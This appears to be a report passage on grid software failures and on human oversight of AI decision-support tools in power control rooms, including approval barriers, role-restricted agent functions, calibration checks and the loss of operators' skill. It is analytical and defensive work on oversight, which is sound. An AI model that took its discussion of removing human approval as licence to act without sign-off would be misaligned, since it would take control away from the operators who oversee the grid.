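The table sorts the failures covered so far by the software most directly involved. Some entries are inferences because official accounts rarely include the type of software. For example, New Zealand's load-shedding tool is listed under fixed rules because it was 14 years old and staff set it up by hand.

| Type | Failure | Cause in the official accounts |
|---|---|---|
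| Fixed rules | Ohio, August 2003 | The alarm program stalled, and operators didn't know |
| Fixed rules | New Zealand, August 2021 | A tool calculated wrong limits for distributors |
| Fixed rules | Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Several causes, including plants with fixed reactive power settings |
| Fixed rules | Texas, March 2026 | A program skipped a check after operators extended a plant's hours |
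| Feedback control | Germany and Austria, January 2019 | Four readings froze after a communication fault |
| Optimisation | Texas, May 2019 | A company's plants reported zero capacity |
| Optimisation | Texas, February 2021 | The pricing formula missed disconnected demand, and a later adjustment lasted too long |
| Optimisation | Victoria, June 2021 | Readings were wrong while a company replaced meters |
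| Optimisation | Australia, August 2022 | An update used default values in the constraints |
| Optimisation | Texas, summer 2023 | Disputed: the monitor blames a reserve rule, ERCOT mainly the heat and high demand |
| Optimisation | California, May 2026 | Wrong input data and software defects |
| Trading platform | Germany, June 2024 | An upgrade made the exchange's system unavailable |
| Database | California, July 2026 | Excessive processing delayed the market's results |
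| Not clear | Finland, November 2023 | A wind forecast was a thousand times too high |
| Not clear | Western Australia, error reported in 2024 | Rooftop solar figures were wrong for 992 intervals |
| Not clear | Texas, October 2025 | An external demand forecast spiked, and the switch to another one failed |

None of these accounts lists a learned model or a language model as a cause. A learned model could have been involved in the last three entries, since forecasts and solar estimates often come from learned models. In Finland, the factor of exactly a thousand looks more like a mix-up of units than something a model learned, but the company kept the details secret. In Texas, an ordinary bug in the switch let the wrong forecast through, whatever caused the spike.

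A table built from official accounts will undercount the failures of learned models, though nobody can say by how much, so a shorter list of failures does not mean they are safer. Dispatch engines and alarm programs have run for decades and have had more time to fail in public. Forecasting errors also tend to leave no incident report, because forecasts are expected to miss sometimes. On two days of low solar output in March 2025, for example, California's operators raised the demand forecast and carried on. If a reserve requirement had been wrong by a similar amount, staff would have had to find the cause and correct the prices.

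### What a wrong label costs

People who blame an AI for a failure will ask for AI remedies, such as an explanation of the model or better training data. Neither would have helped with Australia's false shortage in August 2022, which came from a coding error in an engine that had no training data. Blaming AI would have been even less useful in Texas in 2021, where the $9,000 price lasted too long because of an unclear order.

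Blaming a person can mislead in the same way. Bloomberg called the Finnish price collapse a trader error in its headline, but disciplining or retraining the stand-in who submitted the bid would have left the faulty forecast unchecked.

The opposite mistake is to call a system an optimiser and forget the learned part inside it. Suppose many households have installed electric heating since the two winters that the earlier straight-line forecast learned from. For a night at −5 °C, the forecast predicts demand of 840 MW. The two plants can produce 1,000 MW, so staff expect 160 MW to spare and see no need to arrange more capacity. Actual demand is 910 MW, which leaves 90 MW of reserve when the grid needs 100 MW.

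The meters were accurate and the code had no bugs. A filter for impossible readings would have let 840 MW through, and comparing the engine with its previous version would have shown no difference. Only comparing past forecasts with actual demand on cold nights would have revealed the problem, and a team that thinks it runs an optimiser may not have assigned anyone to do that.

Sellers may call a battery-bidding program "AI" to help sell it, or call a product "optimisation" because that sounds safer to control-room staff and could keep it out of the high-risk class. According to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), a system's intended purpose under the Act includes what the supplier claims in promotional and sales materials. If a company advertises its forecasting program as AI that "prevents blackouts", a regulator may therefore treat preventing blackouts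 as part of the program's intended purpose.

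## Supervising learned models and language models in the control room

Grid operators have long used forecasts from learned models. Grid companies and laboratories are now trying learned models and language models for work closer to the operator's own decisions, such as choosing which lines to switch or interpreting a flood of alarms. In the tools described here, a person still makes the final decision, but this protects the grid only if that person has enough time, data and skill to recognise bad advice.

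### What is in use and what is still research

| Tool | What it does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Learned forecasts | Predict demand, wind and solar output | Established use |
| GridOptions, at the Dutch operator TenneT | Proposes switching plans for the next 24 hours | In the control room, with eight users in 2025 |
| Study assistant at the French operator RTE | Sets up and runs grid simulations from a written request | Preliminary tests in 2026 |
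| eGridGPT and a related alarm tool | Interpret alarms, run simulations and suggest actions | Research at a US national laboratory |
| AI4REALNET assistant | Recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines | European research project |
| ACAT | Recommends ways to keep the grid secure after a failure | Laboratory prototype, tested in 2022 |

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, links machine learning to more accurate forecasts. ERCOT also writes that machine-learning decision-support systems "can assist" operators with real-time recommendations. This statement doesn't establish that operators already rely on such systems.

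GridOptions is one of the first AI-based advisers in a transmission operator's control room, according to Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*. They consider such deployments to be at an early stage.

GridOptions may not be a learned model by the four questions used earlier to sort grid software. It uses "quality-diversity" optimisation, a search that keeps several good but different plans instead of only the best one, so its core is closer to the dispatch engine than to a neural network. Its users still have to judge a plan that they didn't work out themselves, as users of a learned model do.

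The research project AI4REALNET (2026), which also covers railways and air traffic, combines an alarm function with several programs that learn by trial and error. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios for evaluating the project. These are plans for measuring how well people and software work together, including protocols for workload and trust.

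### From a forecast to a switching plan

GridOptions searches for ways to relieve congestion, which occurs when a line or transformer would have to carry more than its limit. Operators can often relieve congestion without paying any plant to change its output. Lines meet at a substation on heavy conductors called busbars, and moving a line from one busbar to another changes the paths power takes through the network.

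Viebahn, Kop and colleagues explain in *GridOptions Tool* that operators leave much of this flexibility unused because there are too many possible combinations. For example, a substation with eight lines and two busbars has 128 arrangements. Ten such substations together have more than a billion trillion, so nobody can try them all.

An operator uses the tool like this:

1. The operator chooses a day and a version of the forecast data.
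2. An overview shows the grid under the default plan, and the operator looks for hours with congestion.
3. A detailed table shows which lines and transformers would exceed their limits, and by how much.
4. If the grid needs action, the operator adds the tool's proposed plans to the overview and compares them.
5. The operator picks a plan and opens its detailed table to check the load on each line and transformer.
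6. A drawing of the substation shows the exact switching actions. Operators sometimes skip it because they already know the actions.

The operator then decides whether to use the plan, and staff carry out the switching. The program has no control over the equipment.

The operator makes the physical check in step 5 by looking at calculated power flows instead of a general score. But the choice in step 1 determines the data in every later view, so if the forecast is wrong, the plan and the figures used to check it are wrong in the same way.

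A plan also has to survive the sudden loss of any one line or plant, which engineers call the N−1 test. Suppose three lines, each with a limit of 500 MW, bring 800 MW to a city:

| Situation | Line A | Line B | Line C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before switching | 520 MW | 180 MW | 100 MW |
| Plan 1 | 380 MW | 300 MW | 120 MW |
| Plan 1 after losing line A | 0 MW | 530 MW | 270 MW |
| Plan 2 | 340 MW | 250 MW | 210 MW |
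| Plan 2 after losing line B | 485 MW | 0 MW | 315 MW |

Both plans end the overload on line A, but Plan 1 fails the N−1 test because line B would have to carry 530 MW. Plan 2 passes if the loss of line B is its worst case. If demand turns out 10 percent higher than forecast and all the flows rise in proportion, losing line B would put about 534 MW on line A. The approved plan would then no longer be safe, even though the calculation was right, because nobody had tested the forecast behind it.

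*Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) presents a demonstration that includes such a test. A learned program suggests switching actions in less than a second, a contingency analysis checks the resulting grid, and the operator decides. The assistant in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) takes less than three seconds. Its developers chose to require the operator's approval. The software can work without it, because they originally trained the underlying program to control a grid by itself.

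### From a written request to a grid study

Language models could help with another part of the job, which is setting up simulations. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, describe how this might work at RTE. They have connected a language model to an existing grid simulator through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking AI programs to other software. The intended process has five steps:

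1. An engineer writes a request, such as a study of what happens if a particular line disconnects.
2. A planning program divides the request into steps and shows them to the engineer, who accepts or changes the plan.
3. Another program calls the simulator, which loads the network and calculates the flows.
4. Software filters the results, because a full list could be too long for the language model to process.
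5. The language model writes a summary, and the engineer checks it before the study moves on.

The simulator, rather than the language model, calculates the power flow, which removes one source of error but leaves others. If the engineer asks about line 171 and the program disconnects line 117, the simulator will return correct results for the wrong line. An engineer who reads only the summary may not notice, so the summary should state which line the simulator disconnected.

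RTE's software can also export a study as an ordinary script, which another engineer can read and rerun without the language model. Detailed results remain available after the filtering, so engineers can still check a limit they care about if the filter has left it out.

Picault and Goubet report that the program completed a multi-step N−1 study in preliminary tests on standard test networks and networks as large as RTE's own. They haven't yet measured its success rate systematically, and user studies at RTE are still to come. The work concerns grid studies, where an engineer can repeat a calculation, not live control.

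Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* describes eGridGPT, a more ambitious control-room tool that his laboratory, the National Laboratory of the Rockies, is developing. It combines language models with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid. Planned uses include handling 1,000 alarms an hour and running 1,000 scenarios in half an hour.

In an example of the related alarm tool, an operator requests an alarm check and simulations. The tool then displays three problems in turn, each with a yes-or-no prompt for a proposed action: restarting the communication link because measurements from many substations have stopped, repeating the power-flow calculation because lines are overloaded, and redispatching AGC because frequency is falling.

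Those three questions look alike on the screen, but redispatching AGC changes the output of power stations, whereas repeating a calculation has no effect on the grid. The operator also needs to know whether the reported overloads come from live measurements, since many had stopped, according to the first message. Given how frozen readings affected the German controller in 2019, answering "yes" to the third question would be hard to justify without that information. Kroposki's slides present a concept with examples but no measurements of how operators perform with it.

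### What tests with operators found

Tests with people who know control rooms are scarce and small. Besides the GridOptions study, *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) tested ACAT, a neural network that recommends what to do if a failure would push the grid past its limits. The test took place in a simulated control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US.

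| | GridOptions | ACAT |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | All eight senior operators who used the tool | One research engineer with control-room experience |
| Task | Eleven guided steps, then free use by three of the operators | Solving simulated problems with and without advice, in trials of about ten minutes |
| Speed | Not measured | Slightly faster without advice, but not a statistically significant difference |
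| Accuracy | No failed steps, and an average score of 90 out of 100 for using the tool | No direct score for the quality of the solutions |
| Workload | Zero out of 100 in the questionnaire | Slightly higher early in the trials with advice, judging by heart rate |
| Reliance on wrong advice | Not tested | Not tested separately, but the engineer often ignored the advice |
| Awareness of the grid | Not measured | Not measured |

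The score of 90 shows that operators could navigate GridOptions, but not that they chose better switching plans than they would have without it. The workload score comes from only three people, two of whom Viebahn and colleagues picked because they did so well in the first part. A score of zero also suggests that the test was calm. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that stress could change the results and that the test included no situations in which the tool gave poor advice.

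The ACAT test shows the risk of trusting a tool too little. The engineer preferred the operations manual and his own experience, partly because the tool's recommendations differed from normal practice. The tool also identified grid locations by number, while operators use substation names, so he had to translate its advice before acting on it. The test had one participant and used a prototype that is now several years old, so its speed result is weak evidence about current tools. The finding about names is still useful because a better model wouldn't fix the mismatch.

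Research on other kinds of AI advice doesn't fill the gap very well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on how people use such advice, finds that many of them used lay users and paid online workers. About a third simulated the AI system instead of building one. Experiments with people who have never run a grid can show how people respond to confident advice in general, but not whether an experienced dispatcher would notice that a proposed plan disconnects a hospital's second supply.

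*Managing the unexpected* (2025) reports an experiment that divided 92 people trained in chemical engineering into four equal groups in a simulated control room, with different levels of support. Only the most advanced level included an AI adviser. Grid researchers could copy this design, because comparing several kinds of support can help separate the effect of AI from that of better alarms or clearer instructions.

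A grid experiment would also need to count how often operators accept a bad plan from the tool. Suppose operators choose a good plan in 90 of 100 cases without help, while a tool proposes a good one in 95. Operators who accept every proposal will score 95, which looks like an improvement even though they catch none of the five bad plans. Operators who correct four of the five but wrongly replace two good plans will score 97, only two points higher, although they accept one bad plan instead of five.

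*Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes ways to measure what operators understand. The EIOC is the simulated control room where the ACAT test took place. In training with staff from four utilities, a trainer asked operators what had changed, what state the grid was in and what they expected next, then rated their answers from 1 to 5. The questions were about the grid itself, so the same method could show whether operators using an AI tool still understand the situation behind its advice.

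Fallon also plans to compare the displays that operators open after an event with an ideal sequence. The first score is the number of displays in both lists divided by the number in either list. Suppose the ideal list has five displays and the operator opens four of them plus one that isn't needed. The score is 4 ÷ 6, or 67 percent. A second score measures the order. If three of the four shared displays are in the right order, that score is 3 ÷ 4, or 75 percent.

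These scores could reveal overreliance before it causes an accident. If operators reach the same decision but stop opening the voltage and AGC displays once a tool starts advising them, their performance may look fine while their awareness declines. Someone would still have to decide whether the skipped displays were necessary, because a good tool should save some steps.

### What official guidance says

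On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published non-binding guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, they advise companies to understand the risks of AI, examine the business case for using it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafe measures.

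According to the guidance, companies typically use predictive machine learning in the layers that run and supervise equipment, and language models in business networks, possibly on data exported from the control system. A language model that reads live alarms and proposes AGC actions, as in Kroposki's example, would go well beyond that typical use.

CISA defines AI more broadly than the EU rules discussed earlier, and includes some fixed automation routines. But it focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents because it considers their safety and security problems more complex.

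Several of the risks it lists apply to control rooms. A model can become less accurate as conditions move away from its training data, as with the winter forecast that missed new electric heating. False alarms can distract operators and lead them to make more errors. Operators who rely too much on AI can overlook critical information that the software has missed, and can lose the skills they need to work without it.

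The International Society of Automation (2025) has proposed "bright-line criteria" to separate acceptable from unacceptable uses of AI in industrial control systems, with the aim of informing US regulators. It is easier to check compliance with a clear limit than with a general duty to be careful. But it is hard to decide where to set the limit, because a language model that summarises an alarm can influence an operator without controlling any equipment.

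### How operators lose practice

Operators get less practice when a tool handles routine problems, but they need that practice most when they have to take over because the tool has failed or a case is too unusual for it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have studied similar problems for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production.

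Grid operators who only approve solutions risk losing the skill of finding them. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) describes operators mostly exploring possible solutions by hand, then testing their choice in a simulation. Operators who do this regularly learn which lines affect one another. Those who pick from a list of finished plans get much less of that experience.

Suppose an operator solves 40 cases of congestion a year by hand, and a new tool then solves 38 of them. The operator now gets a twentieth of the practice, and the two remaining cases are probably among the hardest. The control room's results may improve for years before anyone finds out how much skill the operator has lost.

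Some evidence suggests that grid operators are not yet idle. Svensson, a researcher in Sweden, studied control rooms through interviews and questionnaires and found that a more volatile power system had shifted work from monitoring to action. Acting more often gives operators more practice, but the same volatility is a reason to introduce advisory software, which could take over the part of the work that teaches them most.

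Gaube and colleagues separate several jobs that people tend to group together as oversight. Taking control when the software fails requires a current understanding of the grid. Finding an error in its output requires enough knowledge to recognise the error. Getting a better result than either the person or the software could alone requires both, and the judgement not to override good advice. They warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without any real ability to prevent harm.

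An approval button can easily do that. If a dispatcher has ten seconds to approve a plan that takes five minutes to check, the record will show human approval even though no meaningful check took place. This can also happen without a deadline, because approving recommendations soon becomes a habit when almost all of them are right, much like accepting flagged prices in Australia.

### Checking and limiting the advice

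Power-flow calculations are the best protection against advice that would overload the grid. They apply known physics, and their results don't depend on how convincing the recommendation sounds. For a switching plan, the check should cover N−1 failures and voltage limits as well as flows on the intact network. It should also run automatically, so a busy operator can't forget it.

As the forecast example showed, a check that uses the same inputs will repeat the same mistake. A second forecast would help if it came from an independent source, unlike the duplicated readings in Germany in 2019. A power-flow calculation can't show that a field crew is working on the line unless someone has entered that information.

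Another safeguard is to restrict what the program can do. A study assistant can be allowed to read measurements and run simulations, but not to open a breaker or change AGC. Picault and Goubet want the available functions to depend on the user's role, so that control-room staff can't alter the network's structure in a model meant for planners. The restriction has to be in separate software, since an instruction in a prompt can't enforce it.

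In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) tested this kind of approval barrier on a simulated Greek grid, and it held in every benchmark run. Such a barrier can guarantee that a person approves an action before it is taken, but not that the person's decision is good.

Showing uncertainty could help operators decide which advice needs a closer look. LF Energy, an open-source energy foundation, describes this feature as part of the AI4REALNET assistant. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) gives a grid-control program the related ability to send operators warnings they can interpret. A warning is far more useful if it arrives while operators still have time to study the problem, rather than at the same time as the overload.

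A percentage is useful only if it matches how often the tool has been right. In Kroposki's example, the alarm tool reports rising demand with 95 percent probability. Out of 200 such predictions, about 10 should be wrong. If 40 are wrong, the tool is right only 80 percent of the time, and operators have been trusting it too much. The control room also has to know where the percentage came from. A forecasting program may have calculated it from past errors, whereas a language model can generate it the same way it generates any other text.

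GridOptions shows the operator several plans, with evidence for and against each, instead of asking them to accept or reject one. Viebahn and colleagues argue that this reduces both blind trust and excessive distrust. That sounds plausible, since comparing plans takes more thought than accepting or rejecting one, but a test without bad plans can't confirm it. All the plans may also share a forecast error, in which case showing several offers no more protection than showing one.

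None of these safeguards does much to maintain operators' skill at solving problems by hand. They reduce the number of bad recommendations that reach the grid, but they may also make practice seem less necessary.

### Practising with wrong advice and without the tool

Operators can't learn to catch rare errors from daily work alone. If a tool is right 99 percent of the time and an operator gets one recommendation per shift, the operator will see an average of 1.5 wrong recommendations in a year of 150 shifts. A trainer could include ten wrong recommendations in one day of simulation.

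Such training should include different kinds of errors. One plan might overload a line, which the power-flow check would catch. Another might pass the check but use an old forecast, and a third might overlook the fact that a line is under maintenance. Operators should know that some of the advice is wrong, but not which. The trainer should count both the bad plans they accept and the good ones they reject. Otherwise, operators could get a perfect score by rejecting every plan.

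Fallon's team has a related kind of training in which participants compare cases that a learned model classified correctly with cases it got wrong, then look for what the wrong ones have in common. This could teach operators, for example, to be suspicious of a forecast on the first cold weekend of winter. Fallon does not report how well the method works. Its lessons could also become outdated when the model changes, so a new version needs new examples.

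*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) recommends introducing decision tools gradually, so that operators can learn how they work and come to trust them. Running a tool for a period without acting on its advice would fit this approach. Operators would make their own decision first, then see the tool's plan. This would keep them in practice and give the company a record of whether the operator's decision or the tool's plan was right, though it would take more time than using the tool directly.

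The most direct way for staff to keep their skills is to practise without the tool. A control room could switch it off in some simulation exercises and require staff to find a plan themselves. It should also time them, because a fallback that is sound in principle may be too slow in a real emergency.

Suppose staff need 5 minutes to relieve an overload with the tool and 25 without it. Once managers get used to the faster time, they may allow higher flows on a line that can withstand an overload for only 15 minutes. The manual procedure would then be too slow to protect the grid, even if the staff were as skilled as before. The company would have to lower the flows whenever the tool was unavailable, or keep enough spare capacity to give staff 25 minutes.

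An exercise should also cover partial failures, which are harder to recognise than a blank screen. Like the stalled alarm program in Ohio, an AI adviser could fail without warning if it kept producing fluent summaries of old data. Showing the time of the oldest measurement next to each summary would be a simple way to expose this.

### When approval takes too long

The best argument for more automation is that some events move faster than people can act. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, studied how TenneT's operators make decisions and then designed ways for them to work with AI. They found that forecasts become more certain as an event approaches, but operators have less time to use them.

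In the design Koster and colleagues propose for a sudden outage, the operator reads the warning, looks at existing plans, tells the program which region to focus on, and gives it less than five minutes to find a solution. The operator then compares the options and chooses one. They did not test whether this design works. Even if it does, it would be far too slow for a disturbance like the one in Spain, where the voltage began to cause losses within a minute.

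A faster model would speed up only the calculation. Someone still has to read the plan, check it and give the switching instructions, sometimes by telephone. If those steps take three minutes, cutting the calculation from one minute to one second shortens the whole process by only a quarter. To go much faster, the control room has to remove the human approval or move it earlier.

Relays and governors already act without human approval, but engineers can describe their actions in advance and test them one by one. A learned program that chooses among thousands of switching plans is much harder to test, and it is needed in rare events, which have the fewest past examples.

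A good record in ordinary operation doesn't show that a program will be reliable in an emergency. Even if it advised operators in 30 real, representative emergencies without a mistake, its true error rate could still be almost 10 percent, using the usual 95 percent confidence limit. Most control rooms would have to wait many years for even 30 severe events. Engineers can simulate thousands more, but the simulations will resemble real emergencies only to the extent that the engineers have anticipated what could go wrong.

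Requiring operator approval lets operators use information that the program lacks, such as a field crew's report that a breaker is stuck. It also keeps one bad recommendation from immediately becoming a series of bad actions. But these benefits depend on operators having time to review the recommendation. During a five-second event, they can't use that information, and waiting for their approval means taking no action.

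For some problems, operators could approve a plan before the event. Koster and colleagues propose something close to this for problems that forecasts show hours ahead. The operator adopts a set of plans for different conditions, and the software repeats its studies as forecasts change and warns the operator if the plans stop working. A control room could also let software carry out an approved plan automatically, as long as the measurements agree and the plan still passes the N−1 test.

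In the three-line example, an operator could approve Plan 2 in the afternoon and allow the software to use it if line A goes above 480 MW that evening. The operator would have time to study the plan, and the software wouldn't have to wait for a telephone call. If demand rose 10 percent above the forecast, the new N−1 test would show 534 MW on line A after the loss of line B, and the software would have to leave the switching to the operator. That would be the right response, but the operator would have less time to solve a harder problem.
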